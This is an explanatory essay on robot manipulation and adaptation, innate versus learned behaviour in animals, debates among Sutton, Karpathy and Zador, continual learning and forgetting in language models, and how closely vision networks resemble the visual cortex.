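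Their February 2026 review reports limited progress in robotic assembly generally. One robot inserted four types of rigid connector with 100% success but took 27 seconds for each. The Chinese battery maker CATL claims 99% reliability at human speed for humanoids that plug flexible cables into battery packs, which is harder because the cables twist and sag. If that figure is right and the robots pay for themselves, CATL's result already contradicts Brooks's forecast. Robots were much further from being able to assemble furniture. In the best attempt at a flat-pack shelf, a Berkeley robot held one type of plank in place while a person drove all the screws.

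Some companies have added touch sensors to their robots. Amazon's Vulcan, which picks and stows thousands of kinds of goods in warehouses at close to human speed, uses force sensors to control its grip. Figure, one of the companies Brooks had criticised, fitted its next humanoid with palm cameras and fingertip sensors that detect a force of three grams. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, from January 2026, credits the new sensors with tasks that had not been possible before, such as taking a single pill from a box and pushing exactly 5 millilitres out of a syringe. Figure showed these tasks in videos without giving success rates, and it added the cameras and touch sensors together, so the videos don't show how much touch contributed.

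The same system partly addresses Brooks's complaint about plans. A slow network interprets the scene and sets goals, a faster one uses sight and touch to update joint targets 200 times a second, and a third handles balance 1,000 times a second.

Brooks wrote that visual data alone "can't possibly be enough" for dexterity. He was wrong about the tasks that Physical Intelligence demonstrated, but he may still be right about the many jobs in which the hand hides the contact from every camera. When an interviewer asked Holson how a robot would find keys in a pocket, Holson said that nobody knows yet. A wrist camera wouldn't help inside a pocket, so the robot would need touch or some other sensor that works in the dark.

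### Laundry in strangers' homes

The larger problem in 2026 was unfamiliar surroundings. Most demonstrations used robots that had practised the same task in the same room, and Rivière and Denain advise readers to assume that a skill won't transfer unless someone has shown that it does. They found good evidence of transfer for only two household jobs, folding laundry and tidying.

Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) adds to this evidence with a model, released in April, that folded laundry, made espresso and built boxes about as well as separate models the company had trained for each job. More surprisingly, the model also folded T-shirts with a pair of heavy industrial arms for which the company had no recordings of folding. It succeeded in 80% of attempts, according to The Decoder. This matched the first attempts of expert human operators, who averaged 375 hours of experience controlling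 robots but had never folded with these arms. Because the operators worked through the same clumsy grippers, the comparison shows that the model could use an unfamiliar body as well as a practised operator, but not how either compares with somebody folding by hand.

The model had more trouble with new tasks than with new bodies. When the company asked it to put a sweet potato in an air fryer, which barely appeared in its training, the model made a few false starts and did part of the job. It did much better when a person talked it through the steps.

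In the largest published test in homes, Figure sent humanoids into 30 rented homes around San Francisco in September 2026 to tidy a living room, make a bed and fold towels. The robots succeeded in 237 of 420 attempts, or 56%, according to 凤凰网's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026). 华尔街见闻's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务* reports that they got no credit for part of a job, so a robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys to pass the tidying test. Any human intervention for safety counted as a failure. It also reports that Figure had trained the robots on the same three tasks in other places, so only the homes and objects were new to them.

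Figure trained a second version of the model on the same tasks but without a huge collection of recordings of people doing everyday activities. That version succeeded 9% of the time. The difference is strong evidence that robots can learn a lot about handling objects from human behaviour, which Brooks had doubted. It doesn't settle the argument about touch, because the experiment varied the training data, not the sensors.

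A success rate of 56% is low for a household. If the three jobs were equally hard and failures were independent, a robot would finish all three on about 18% of visits. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, sees a substantial gap between these results and dependable housework. Fung, in *Humanoid robots may be able to sprint and box*, proposes doing the laundry as the real test of a humanoid, and folding is only the last step of that job, after collecting the clothes, sorting them and working an unfamiliar washing machine.

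People usually stand by to help when robots do such work commercially. Physical Intelligence (2026) describes robots that fold clothes in a San Francisco laundromat while remote specialists correct bad folds. Another customer's robot packed warehouse orders for a full shift at 96.4% autonomy, with people taking over for the rest. These robots also rely on outside support, though a business can profit from them if one person can watch several at once.

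### Heavy loads and missing legs

All these robots had bodies in working order. In 2024, heavy loads and damaged legs still troubled robots far more than animals.

People deal with a new load by predicting it and then correcting the prediction. Johansson's research, as Brooks summarises it, found that people judge what an object is made of, prepare a suitable force and adjust quickly if they were wrong. The prediction also changes with practice. In an experiment by Reza Shadmehr and Ferdinando Mussa-Ivaldi (1994), volunteers moved a handle towards targets while a motor pushed it off course. Their paths bent at first and gradually straightened. When the motor stopped pushing, the paths bent the other way because the volunteers were still compensating for the push.

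Insects adjust to injury even faster. A cockroach normally moves three legs at a time, the front and back legs on one side together with the middle leg on the other. If it lost both middle legs and kept this pattern, it would lift both feet on one side at once and tip over. The zoologist G. M. Hughes found in the 1950s that these cockroaches immediately start moving their legs in diagonal pairs, like a trotting horse. The timing of each leg depends partly on signals about which other legs are carrying weight, so losing a leg changes the pattern, probably without any learning.

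A robot can estimate a new load from its own movements. Force equals mass times acceleration, so if its motors push as hard as before and the body speeds up half as much, the mass has doubled. Ashish Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *RMA: Rapid Motor Adaptation for Legged Robots*, built a controller for a four-legged robot around this kind of inference:

1. In simulation, a policy learns to walk while the simulator supplies the true load, friction and motor strength, which a network compresses into eight numbers.
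2. A second network learns to estimate those eight numbers from the last half-second of joint readings and commands.
3. On the real robot, which has no access to the true values, the policy uses the estimate, and the second network keeps updating it.

The robot recovered its footing after stepping onto an oily surface. It weighed about 12 kilograms and could carry roughly its own weight. A rhinoceros beetle can carry far more relative to its weight, but small animals are stronger for their size because strength depends on the cross-section of a muscle and weight on the volume of the body. A dog would be a fairer comparison, and few dogs could walk far carrying their own weight.

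Losing a leg changes a robot's body too much for a small correction to its gait to be enough. For *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2015), Antoine Cully, Jeff Clune and colleagues simulated about 13,000 ways for a six-legged robot to walk and stored a predicted speed for each. After the damage, the robot tried the most promising gait, measured its real speed and revised its predictions for similar gaits. It repeated this until no other gait looked likely to be much faster. In under two minutes, it found a way to limp along.

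A more recent controller needs no stored list. *LocoFormer* (Min Liu, Deepak Pathak and Ananye Agarwal, 2025) trained one network on many different simulated bodies and gave it a much longer memory of its own recent movements. The network could control real robots it had not encountered in training, and it kept them moving after motor failures and changes in weight. In extreme cases, the robot fell at first but did better on later attempts, using its memory of the earlier falls. The network's connections did not change, so this learning lasts only as long as the memory.

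Arguably, as with Ace, the engineers did the adapting in advance by choosing which bodies and failures to simulate. Much the same is true of the cockroach, whose response to losing a leg comes mostly from inherited circuits. A clearer difference is that a young cockroach can regrow the leg when it moults, while the robot needs a technician to repair it.

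## Does robust general behaviour require learning the way animals do?

A cockroach that loses both middle legs and starts trotting on the other four is mostly using circuits it inherited. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, thinks most animal behaviour also relies mainly on inherited circuits. In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn* (2019), he argues that AI researchers, who have long wondered how children and young animals manage with so little instruction, should look at what an animal already has at birth. Many of them had expected the answer to be a better learning algorithm.

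### How much can genes specify?

Spiders can hunt from birth, and a colt walks within hours. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different lengths and shapes, and a mouse raised by a foster mother of another species still digs its own species' burrow. Evolution tends to favour these inborn abilities. A species whose young are born with 98% of their adult ability will lose fewer of them than one whose young start at 50% and need a month to catch up. Learning is useful for details that can't be encoded in genes in advance. A fruit-eating animal may inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local trees are.

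But genes cannot list the connections of a large brain. DNA has four letters, so each letter carries two bits, and the three billion letters of the human genome can hold

3 × 10⁹ × 2 = 6 × 10⁹ bits, or 0.75 gigabytes

A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with at least 1,000 connections each, or 10¹⁴ connections. Specifying where one connection ends means picking one neuron out of 10¹¹, which takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits. A full list would need

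10¹⁴ × 37 = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits

That is about 600,000 times what the genome can hold, even if every letter described the brain. Zador puts the shortfall at six orders of magnitude or more, which is slightly too high. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections. Listing those connections the same way takes about 58,000 bits, which fits easily in a genome, and the wiring is indeed nearly the same from worm to worm.

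A large brain therefore has to grow from rules. For example, the rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" can wire a grid of any size. Zador calls the limit on what genes can pass on the *genomic bottleneck*. He suspects that it helps, because the genome has room only for general rules, which are more likely to work in new situations. The visual and auditory parts of the cortex have very similar wiring, which fits this idea. The marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times the size of ours, so a longer description of the brain was possible. A follow-up, *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, treats the genome as a compressed version of a network's connections. Its results suggest that the compression pushes a network towards simple circuits that it can reuse and adapt.

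The arithmetic shows that a human brain can't be fully specified in advance, and the deer mice show that an animal's brain isn't a blank slate either. We can infer little about machines from either fact, because engineers can copy every connection of a trained network into its successor and so avoid the bottleneck. A language model with 70 billion connection strengths, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, nearly 190 times as much as the human genome. If compression does improve generalisation, engineers could compress a network without copying anything else about the brain.

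Zador goes further and argues that only a machine structured like a brain could have all the abilities people call general intelligence, which he considers a specialised human set. He therefore rejects the comparison with aeroplanes, since a plane outflies a bird but can't dive into the sea and catch a fish. In 2019 he could also point out that neural networks were nowhere near a four-year-old in language or reasoning. By 2025 language models were winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad without having been given a brain's wiring rules. His argument has held up better for the abilities of dogs and spiders.

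### The embodied Turing test

Zador was also one of the 27 researchers behind the 2022 NeuroAI proposal, which introduced the *embodied Turing test* as a new target for AI. An artificial animal, either a robot or a simulation, passes if observers can't distinguish its behaviour from that of the real animal. The test depends on the species, so an artificial beaver would have to build dams and an artificial squirrel to jump through trees.

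They suggest starting with worms and flies and working up through fish and rodents to primates. Researchers already have detailed recordings of how these animals move, realistic models of their muscles and tendons, and measurements of their brain activity. Most of the testing could take place in simulation. They assume that perception and movement, which evolved over more than 500 million years, are the hard part of intelligence. Abstract thought is recent by comparison, so a machine with the abilities of a mouse might be most of the way to human intelligence.

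Flexibility is the skill Zador and colleagues most want to capture. A network that beats people at a video game can fail when a few pixels change. A self-driving car may treat an empty plastic bag as a dangerous obstacle because it has no concept of a bag.

Although neuroscientists proposed the test, a machine with nothing like a brain could pass it, because it judges only behaviour. The proposal's case for neuroscience rests on a guess that it offers the quickest route to such a machine. The test can also fail a capable machine for behaving differently from the animal it imitates, a weakness Turing saw in his own game. A robot beaver that built a stronger dam in half the time would fail, because no real beaver does that. To measure capability, it would be better to check whether the dam holds.

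The expected order of progress was also wrong. Language models became good at mathematics and programming before any machine had the general abilities of a mouse. A defender of the plan could reply that the models learned from text written by people with bodies, and so benefited from basic abilities they didn't have to develop themselves. That may be right, but engineers can still produce abstract ability without first recreating an animal.

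In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, written after an August 2025 workshop, Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026) hypothesise that embodiment is necessary but not sufficient for general intelligence, and that language models may have only a simulated form of it. One of their reasons is that the only agreed examples of intelligent agents have bodies. This is weak evidence. Until 1903, the only heavier-than-air things that could both power and steer their flight were animals that flapped their wings, yet aeroplanes fly without flapping. Their definition of embodiment is also broad enough to include simulated systems, provided that they sense and act on their surroundings and keep an identity over time. A software agent that worked for months in a company's files might nearly qualify, so the hypothesis requires less biology than it first appears to.

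Dehghani and Levin (2024), in *Bio-inspired AI*, point out that single cells solve problems, and that a slime mould can find the shortest path through a maze without any neurons. They want AI to copy how living things are organised at every scale, from molecules upwards. But their examples also show that quite different mechanisms can solve similar problems, and they warn that biology should "inspire, not constrain" the design of AI.

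### The bitter lesson

*The Bitter Lesson* (2019), by Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, is the best-known argument against building ideas about the mind into machines. Sutton looks back over 70 years of AI and finds the same pattern in several fields. Researchers build what they know about a problem into their methods, which helps at first. Progress then levels off, and a simpler method that can use far more computation overtakes theirs.

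Chess is the clearest case. Most researchers wanted programs to use human understanding of the game, but the program that beat the world champion in 1997 won by searching enormous numbers of moves. About 20 years later, Go programs succeeded by combining search with learning from games against themselves. In a speech-recognition contest in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract. Computer vision researchers eventually replaced hand-designed detectors for edges and shapes with networks that learn their own. Sutton's explanation is that computation keeps getting cheaper, which improves search and learning but mostly doesn't improve hand-built knowledge.

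Sutton criticises attempts to build in "how we think we think", which is different from copying biology. He still wants designers to build in general methods for discovering things, and Zador's wiring rules could be such methods. They disagree more about content, since Zador thinks evolution supplies a large part of an animal's behaviour, whereas Sutton wants machines to discover such things for themselves. In Sutton's account of vision, modern networks still use one idea from biology, convolution, which applies the same small detector across a whole image.

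These examples also come from problems where experience is easy to get. A chess or Go program can play millions of games against itself under exact rules, and speech researchers could collect recordings. More computation can't provide experience with a stranger's laundry unless someone can simulate laundry accurately.

### Why does Sutton reject language models?

A large language model is a network trained to predict the next piece of a text. Such models improve with more computation, so many people who build them think *The Bitter Lesson* supports their approach. Sutton disagrees in *Richard Sutton*, his September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He objects that language models have no goals and stop learning once they are in use.

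Sutton defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, and he argues that predicting text isn't a goal because it changes nothing in the world. Without a goal there is no right thing to say, so there is nothing to check the model's knowledge against. A language model learns what a person would say in a situation, while an animal learns what will happen if it acts. If something unexpected happens in a conversation, the model's connection strengths, or *weights*, stay the same.

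He thinks no amount of training in advance can make up for this, because the world is far more complex than any mind, an idea he calls the *big world hypothesis*. A new employee, for example, becomes useful by learning what particular clients like and how a particular company works, and nobody could have put all of that into a training set.

Sutton's alternative is an agent that learns from experience throughout its life. It has a policy for choosing actions, a way of perceiving its situation, a model of what its actions will lead to, and a value function, which estimates how well things are going. The value function allows the agent to learn from distant rewards by a method called temporal difference learning. In its simplest form, the agent calculates after each step

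surprise = reward + new estimate − old estimate

Suppose a chess player's estimated chance of winning rises from 50% to 65% after the player captures a piece. This surprise of 0.15 immediately strengthens the player's tendency to make such moves, long before the game ends. Sutton thinks someone starting a company learns the same way over ten years, because each sign of progress works as a small reward.

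Patel replied that engineers already train language models by reinforcement learning to solve mathematical problems, which seems to give them a goal. Sutton accepted that such a system is "in some way" given the goal of finding a proof, but said mathematics is a special case because its rules are known, while the consequences of actions in the physical world have to be learned. This concession limits his objection about goals to pure text predictors, which matters because AI companies were already adding reinforcement learning to their main models. It does not affect his objection about learning during use.

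By 2026 Sutton had founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. Their joint interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, is more conciliatory about training on text. Javed says companies can do as much of it as they like, and that his only big disagreement is that they don't let the models learn afterwards. Sutton adds that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends", but that in practice people who value human knowledge have tended to neglect learning. Both men take inspiration from animals but don't feel bound to copy them.

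### Karpathy's ghosts

Andrej Karpathy, who worked at OpenAI in its early years, replied to the 2025 interview with *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025), in which he objects to the idea that animals learn from scratch. A newborn zebra can run after its mother within a few dozen minutes. It couldn't do this if it began by twitching its muscles at random, as a reinforcement learner does at the start of training. Evolution has already given it most of what it needs. Engineers can't rerun evolution, but they do have an enormous amount of text to train models on.

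Karpathy therefore calls *pretraining*, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, "our crappy evolution". It brings a network to a point where learning by trial and error can begin to work. He compares the result to a ghost, an imperfect replica of humanity made from its documents, rather than to an animal. He thinks engineers might gradually make these ghosts more like animals, or the two might stay as different as planes and birds. Zador had similarly compared training to evolution six years earlier, when he suggested that "supervised evolution" would be as good a name as "supervised learning" for training a network on labelled examples.

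Patel raised a weak point in the comparison when he interviewed Karpathy two weeks later. The genome is too small to hold much knowledge, so evolution must supply mainly the ability to learn, whereas pretraining supplies facts. In Patel's *Andrej Karpathy*, Karpathy replies that pretraining does both, because a network absorbing facts also develops general skills, such as picking up a pattern from a few examples in its instructions. He suspects that the facts hold models back by encouraging them to rely on memory, and he would like to remove many of the facts and keep what he calls the "cognitive core". This idea is close to Zador's bottleneck, though Karpathy arrived at it from the behaviour of language models.

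### Where exactly do they disagree?

Sutton and Karpathy agree on more than the exchange suggests. Both say that animals don't learn by being given the correct movement for every situation, as a language model is given the correct next word. Both want machines that keep learning, and Karpathy accepts that people shape today's models at every stage. They differ on how a learner should start. Sutton told Patel that beginning without a goal was "exactly starting in the wrong place", and that researchers who begin with human knowledge get locked into it. Karpathy thinks human knowledge is the only practical place to begin.

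The Go program AlphaGo first learned from human games, and it lost to its successor AlphaZero, which learned only by playing against itself. This supports Sutton, though Karpathy thinks Go is too simple and closed for the result to reveal much about the real world. Karpathy's own example is Universe, an OpenAI project that tried to train an agent to operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse. Random clicking almost never earned a reward, so the agent had almost nothing to learn from. Later agents built on language models were much more competent at the same kind of work.

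Robots provide evidence for both sides. The marathon robot RAIBO2 learned to run by reinforcement learning in simulation, without copying an animal's movements. Figure's household robots did far better when their training included recordings of everyday human activity. So far, learning from experience alone has worked where a simulator can supply plenty of accurate practice, and learning from people has helped a great deal in tasks that are hard to simulate that well. Sutton would say that the success of learning from people is temporary, and nothing up to 2026 rules that out.

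Sutton and Karpathy also disagree about squirrels. Sutton thinks understanding a squirrel would take us almost all the way to understanding human intelligence. Karpathy doubts that a squirrel shows what learning alone can do, since much of what looks like learning in a young animal is the brain maturing. The evidence from deer mice and the newborn zebra supports Karpathy on this point, but it doesn't show that text is a good substitute for evolution. Karpathy puts the chance that he is wrong at more than 10%.

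### How does a transformer differ from a brain?

Nearly all large language models use a design called the *transformer*. It divides text into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and turns each into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a fixed stack of layers. In each layer, every token produces a query (roughly, what it is looking for), a key (what it offers) and a value (the information it will pass on). The attention that token *i* pays to an earlier token *j* is proportional to

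exp(*qᵢ* · *kⱼ* / √*d*)

where *qᵢ* is the query of token *i*, *kⱼ* is the key of token *j*, the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results, and *d* is the length of the lists. The layer mixes the tokens' values in these proportions. In "the cup fell off the table and it broke", the token "it" can draw on information from "cup". The last layer gives a probability for every possible next token.

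| | Transformer | Brain |
|---|---|---|
| Connections | Signals pass one way through a fixed stack of layers | Circuits loop back on themselves |
| Learning rule | A program calculates how each weight affected the error and adjusts them all together | Connections change largely through local activity and chemical signals, and the full rule is unknown |
| Memory | Weights stay fixed during use, while recent text remains available exactly | Experience keeps changing the connections, and sleep helps to make memories last |
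| Time | One step per token, with nothing in between | Continuous activity, with learning over anything from seconds to years |

The difference in connections matters less in practice than it appears in the table. When a model writes, each token it produces becomes part of its next input, so the whole process has a loop even though the network doesn't. The model can therefore write down a step of a problem, detect a mistake and start again. Brains seem to use looping circuits to work out efficiently which earlier events led to a later result. Zador and colleagues say that engineers use transformers partly because they have no comparably efficient way to train looping networks.

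The contrast in memory is much sharper. Patel estimated it for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, a Meta model trained on about 15 trillion tokens. (A parameter is an adjustable number in a network, usually a weight.) The model's weights take up about 0.07 bits for each token of training text. When the model reads text during use, it stores about 320 kilobytes per token, some 35 million times as much. Karpathy compares the knowledge in the weights to a hazy recollection of something read a year ago, and the text in front of the model, called its *context*, to working memory. A model therefore answers questions about a book much better when the relevant chapter is in its context.

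People can learn a colleague's name on Monday and still know it a year later, without long training or keeping the whole of Monday in mind. Fellous and colleagues point out that language models lack this middle ground, because their weights stop changing after a long and expensive training stage.

### Why do networks forget?

The hard part of continual learning is keeping what was learned before. If engineers simply carry on training a network on new material, it often loses old abilities, a problem known as *catastrophic forgetting*. A network with only two weights is enough to show why. Suppose that its output is

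output = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂

and that it has learned to answer 2 when its inputs are (1, 1), with both weights equal to 1. Now engineers train it to answer 3 to the inputs (1, 0). Only *w*₁ affects this answer, so training raises *w*₁ to 3 and leaves *w*₂ alone. The network gets the new question right, but it now answers 4 to the old one. Nothing discouraged the change, because the old example was no longer part of the training.

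Forgetting was avoidable here, since weights of 3 and −1 fit both examples, and training on the two together would find those weights. But the network could not also learn to output 5 for (0, 1), because it has only two weights and the first two examples already determine both. A network can therefore forget because its training no longer includes the old examples or because it has too few weights to fit the old and new ones together.

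Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, found both effects in real models. They trained a small transformer to add three-digit numbers, then to reverse digits, then to sort them, and finally to add and keep only the last three digits of the result. With ordinary training, its accuracy on earlier tasks collapsed each time it learned a new one. The forgetting disappeared when they used *replay*, which meant having the network generate examples of the old tasks before each new stage and mixing these into the training.

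For larger models, they minimised

total error = error on new material + *λ* × change in predictions on old material

where *λ* sets how strongly to protect what the model already knows. They taught Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a model with about a billion parameters, to write Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. To get old material, they gave the model nothing but the marker that begins a document, and it wrote passages much like its original training text. Ordinary training lowered its scores on tests of science and general knowledge, while replay prevented almost all of the loss.

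Replay can't increase a model's capacity, however. Language models can store roughly 2 to 4 bits per parameter. Marek and colleagues trained a model with 6 million parameters on 100 billion tokens, which left it close to full. It could then improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English. A model trained on 20 tokens per parameter learned Spanish without that loss. Companies train some small models on up to 60,000 tokens per parameter to make them cheap to run, so those models are likely to be poor candidates for further learning.

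Brains seem to use replay as well. Neuroscientists have recorded sleeping rats' brains repeating patterns of activity from the day, and Fellous and colleagues credit sleep with making new memories last while hardly disturbing old ones. An engineer could work out the method without knowing about sleep, because the arithmetic in the two-weight example is enough to show that mixing old and new examples prevents forgetting. Replay is therefore not evidence that machines must copy biology here. Brains and machines again share a principle but carry it out with different parts.

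### Can machines do without the biological solution?

Replay is one of several methods that worked in 2025 and 2026. In *Continual Learning in Transition*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) review many of them and group them by when a system learns, where it stores what it learns and how it updates. Some methods limit changes to the weights that matter most for old tasks, and others give each new task its own part of the network. Reinforcement learning tends to cause less forgetting than training on other people's examples, probably because the model learns from its own answers, so its behaviour shifts less at each step.

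One study in the review found that a model that appears to have forgotten an old task may still have the knowledge but no longer apply it, and that freezing the lower layers largely prevents this. Another found that larger models forgot more, among models of 1 to 7 billion parameters, which seems to conflict with the finding by Marek and colleagues that larger models forget less. The results may differ because Marek and colleagues compared models that started out equally good, whereas a larger model usually starts out better and has more to lose.

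Replay also works at a larger scale than in the Verilog experiment. According to Hou and colleagues, a 10-billion-parameter model learned from large amounts of new text with almost no forgetting when engineers mixed in a little of the old text. *TFGN* (2026) describes changing the network's design instead of using replay. An 8-billion-parameter model with this change was trained on three rounds of new text, each a billion tokens long, and scored −0.007 on a standard measure of forgetting, where zero means no forgetting.

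These results show that engineers can manage forgetting when they choose the material, run the training and check the outcome. An animal learns without such outside support, from a single stream of events that never repeat exactly, while it is busy doing something else.

The most common substitute for learning the way animals do leaves the model's weights unchanged. A program can keep a long record of its work in its context, or write notes to a file and read them at the start of the next session. Hou and colleagues describe memory systems that last across sessions and libraries where a software agent saves procedures that worked for reuse. Much of what matters for the new employee in Sutton's example can be stored this way. A client's preferences, for instance, fit in a file, which won't fade as a person's memory might.

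Long contexts take a lot of memory, though. At 320 kilobytes per token, a million tokens would take up 320 gigabytes, more than twice the size of the 70-billion-parameter model that processes them. Notes are far smaller, but they help only if the program writes down the right things and finds them again when they're needed.

Notes are also better for facts than for skills. Javed gives the example of people who lose *proprioception*, the sense of where their limbs are. At first they can't walk, but over two or three years they relearn how by watching their feet. No written instruction could replace that practice. A model can gain some skill within its context, but loses it when the context is cleared. The robot controller LocoFormer, for example, did better with its earlier falls in memory.

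**Retraining in batches.** Companies can also update a model's weights at intervals. According to Javed, the makers of Cursor, a programming tool, collect data from large numbers of users and use it to update the model that suggests code. Averaging over so many people prevents one odd example from damaging the whole network, but it also prevents any user from teaching the model something particular to their own work. The method does have one advantage over animal learning, because every copy of the model gets the improvement at once, while every child has to learn to walk separately.

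In November 2026 Jiajun Fan and colleagues reported a more unusual approach, in which a model edits its own weights. Faisal (2026), in *An AI Model Just Rewrote Its Own Weights*, describes how a 27-billion-parameter model examined its failures on mathematical problems, found a pattern of internal activity that separated finished answers from those that had run out of space, and weakened that pattern. Its accuracy rose by 6.6 percentage points on 490 problems it had not seen. Downes (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, thinks people might come to see the paper as a major turning point. The experiment shows that a model can improve its weights without a training run. But the model had graded answers to work from, and it seems to have fixed a bad habit, which is much easier than taking in months of new experience.

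Sutton and Javed want a model that learns from its own stream of experience, and Sutton told Sequoia Capital that forgetting is "totally curable". Part of the cure is to give each weight its own step size, which sets how far the weight moves in response to an error. Most weights would hardly move, so a new example couldn't undo what they had learned. This would fail in the two-weight network, because protecting *w*₁ also prevents the network from learning the new answer. The other part of the cure is an algorithm called continual backprop, which provides the spare units the method needs. It keeps adding units with random weights, and training then determines which ones are useful.

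Javed doesn't expect this to work on existing models, because a network has to learn its step sizes along with everything else from the start of training. He and Sutton hoped to demonstrate it within a couple of years. As of 2026, machines had substitutes for much of what continual learning does for an animal, particularly for facts and for skills that many users share. But nobody had shown a large model learning a new job over months from its own experience, as people routinely do, without losing old abilities or being retrained by engineers.

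## Do systems built without copying the brain come to resemble it?

Brains and machines can both use replay without one copying the other. If many tasks have only a few solutions, a machine that copies nothing from biology might still end up resembling it. In evolution, similarly, octopuses and mammals developed eyes separately. Despite their differences, both kinds of eye use a lens to focus an image on a sheet of light-sensitive cells, because optics allows few other ways to form a bright, sharp image.

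Neuroscientists call the general version of this idea the *contravariance principle*, and *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) uses it to interpret its results. The principle holds that the more a task demands, the fewer ways there are to do it. Many different programs can tell a black picture from a white one, but far fewer can recognise a dog from any angle and in any light, so two systems that can both recognise the dog are more likely to work alike. If the principle applies to brains and machines, networks should become more brain-like as they get better at what brains do.

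### Two ways to measure resemblance

To test this, researchers show the same pictures to an animal and a network, then compare the firing of the animal's neurons with the activations (output numbers) of the network's units. Nobody knows in advance which unit should correspond to which neuron, so the comparison has to be indirect.

One method, *linear predictivity*, tries to predict each neuron from a weighted sum of the units. Suppose a neuron fires 10 times a second at a picture that activates only the first of a network's two units, and 4 times a second at a picture that activates only the second. The fitted formula is

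predicted firing = 10 × unit 1 + 4 × unit 2

For a new picture that half-activates both units, the formula predicts 7. Real studies use thousands of units and pictures, and the score is usually the correlation between predicted and actual firing on pictures that weren't used to fit the formula. A neuron's response varies between showings of the same picture, so researchers often divide the score by the highest score this noise allows.

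The other method, *representational similarity analysis*, needs no fitting. It compares systems by which pictures produce similar patterns of activity in each one. In this invented example, 0 means two pictures produce the same pattern, and higher numbers mean less similar patterns.

| Pair of pictures | Difference in the brain | Difference in the network |
|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | 0.2 | 0.1 |
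| Cat and car | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Dog and car | 0.8 | 0.7 |

The two columns have a correlation of 0.96, so the network and the brain region group these pictures in nearly the same way.

Both methods can overstate how closely a network resembles the brain. Linear predictivity lets researchers combine the network's units in whatever weighted mix best predicts the neurons, so a network can score high even if no single unit behaves like a neuron. It also tests only whether the units predict the neurons, so a network could score well if it contained everything in a brain region plus a great deal that the region lacks. *Bidirectional representational alignment between biological and artificial neural networks* (2026) therefore also tests whether the neurons predict the units.

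### Networks that predict the visual cortex

The first strong evidence of convergence came from image recognition. In 2012 a network called AlexNet began the modern boom in neural networks. About a year later, Daniel Yamins and colleagues found that networks trained for tasks such as naming objects responded to pictures much like neurons in a monkey's inferior temporal (IT) cortex, a late stage of the visual pathway. According to *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025), a network trained only to classify objects even matched these neurons better than one trained directly to predict them.

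For some years, artificial networks that were better at recognizing objects also tended to resemble the brain more closely. Researchers usually measure recognition on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. *Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs* (2019) compared ImageNet accuracy with Brain-Score, a public benchmark that combines several tests of resemblance to the brain. The two had a correlation of 0.90 among networks with less than 70% accuracy, but no significant relationship above 70%.

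Learning accounts for only part of the match. *Sparse components distinguish visual pathways & their alignment to neural networks* (2025) reports that a trained AlexNet predicted activity in the ventral stream, the brain's main pathway for recognising objects, with a correlation of 0.180. For an untrained AlexNet, with random weights, the correlation was 0.091, so about half of the score came from the network's layout and the pictures. The trained network predicted two other visual pathways about equally well, but under a stricter measure its match with them fell to between 0.04 and 0.06, while its match with the ventral stream was 0.187. This is better evidence for convergence than the original scores, because the resemblance is specific to the pathway that, like the network, recognises objects.

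The largest study so far is Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026), in *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, which covers more than 600 networks and eight sets of recordings from monkeys and people. A curve of roughly this form fitted the results:

resemblance = ceiling − *A* × (amount of training)^(−*α*)

Here *A* and *α* are positive constants, so more training always helps, but by less and less as the network approaches the ceiling. Every set of recordings showed this levelling off. More training pictures helped more than a larger network did.

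Gokce and colleagues also tested whether a brain-like design makes a difference. CORnet-S, a network with loops modelled on the visual cortex, matched the brain well after very little training, while transformers started far behind. With enough training the gap narrowed and some transformers overtook CORnet-S, so the brain-like design mainly helped when pictures were scarce. The resemblance also doesn't depend on convolution, which engineers took from the visual cortex. Standard vision transformers don't use convolution as convolutional networks do, yet they reach a similar level of resemblance.

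### More accurate but less brain-like

Linsley and colleagues found that networks' Brain-Score results as models of inferotemporal cortex improved until the networks reached about 70% accuracy on ImageNet. At that point, they explained roughly half of the variation in neural activity that a perfect model could explain. The best scores then fell as accuracy rose, whereas they should have kept rising if harder tasks forced brain-like solutions. *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models of inferotemporal visual cortex* (2023) had already reported the decline.

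Linsley and colleagues found the same pattern in a second set of monkey recordings, using hundreds of networks from a standard library. Of these networks, 111 recognised objects as accurately as people, and four did better. One of the four, EVA-02 from 2023, matched IT cortex no better than a small network from 2019.

As networks got better at recognising objects, Gokce and colleagues found that their resemblance to the brain eventually levelled off, while Linsley and colleagues found that it eventually declined. The choice of networks may explain the difference. Gokce and colleagues mainly varied the size and training of networks in a controlled series, while Linsley and colleagues followed the best match to the brain at each level of accuracy among networks that many teams had built.

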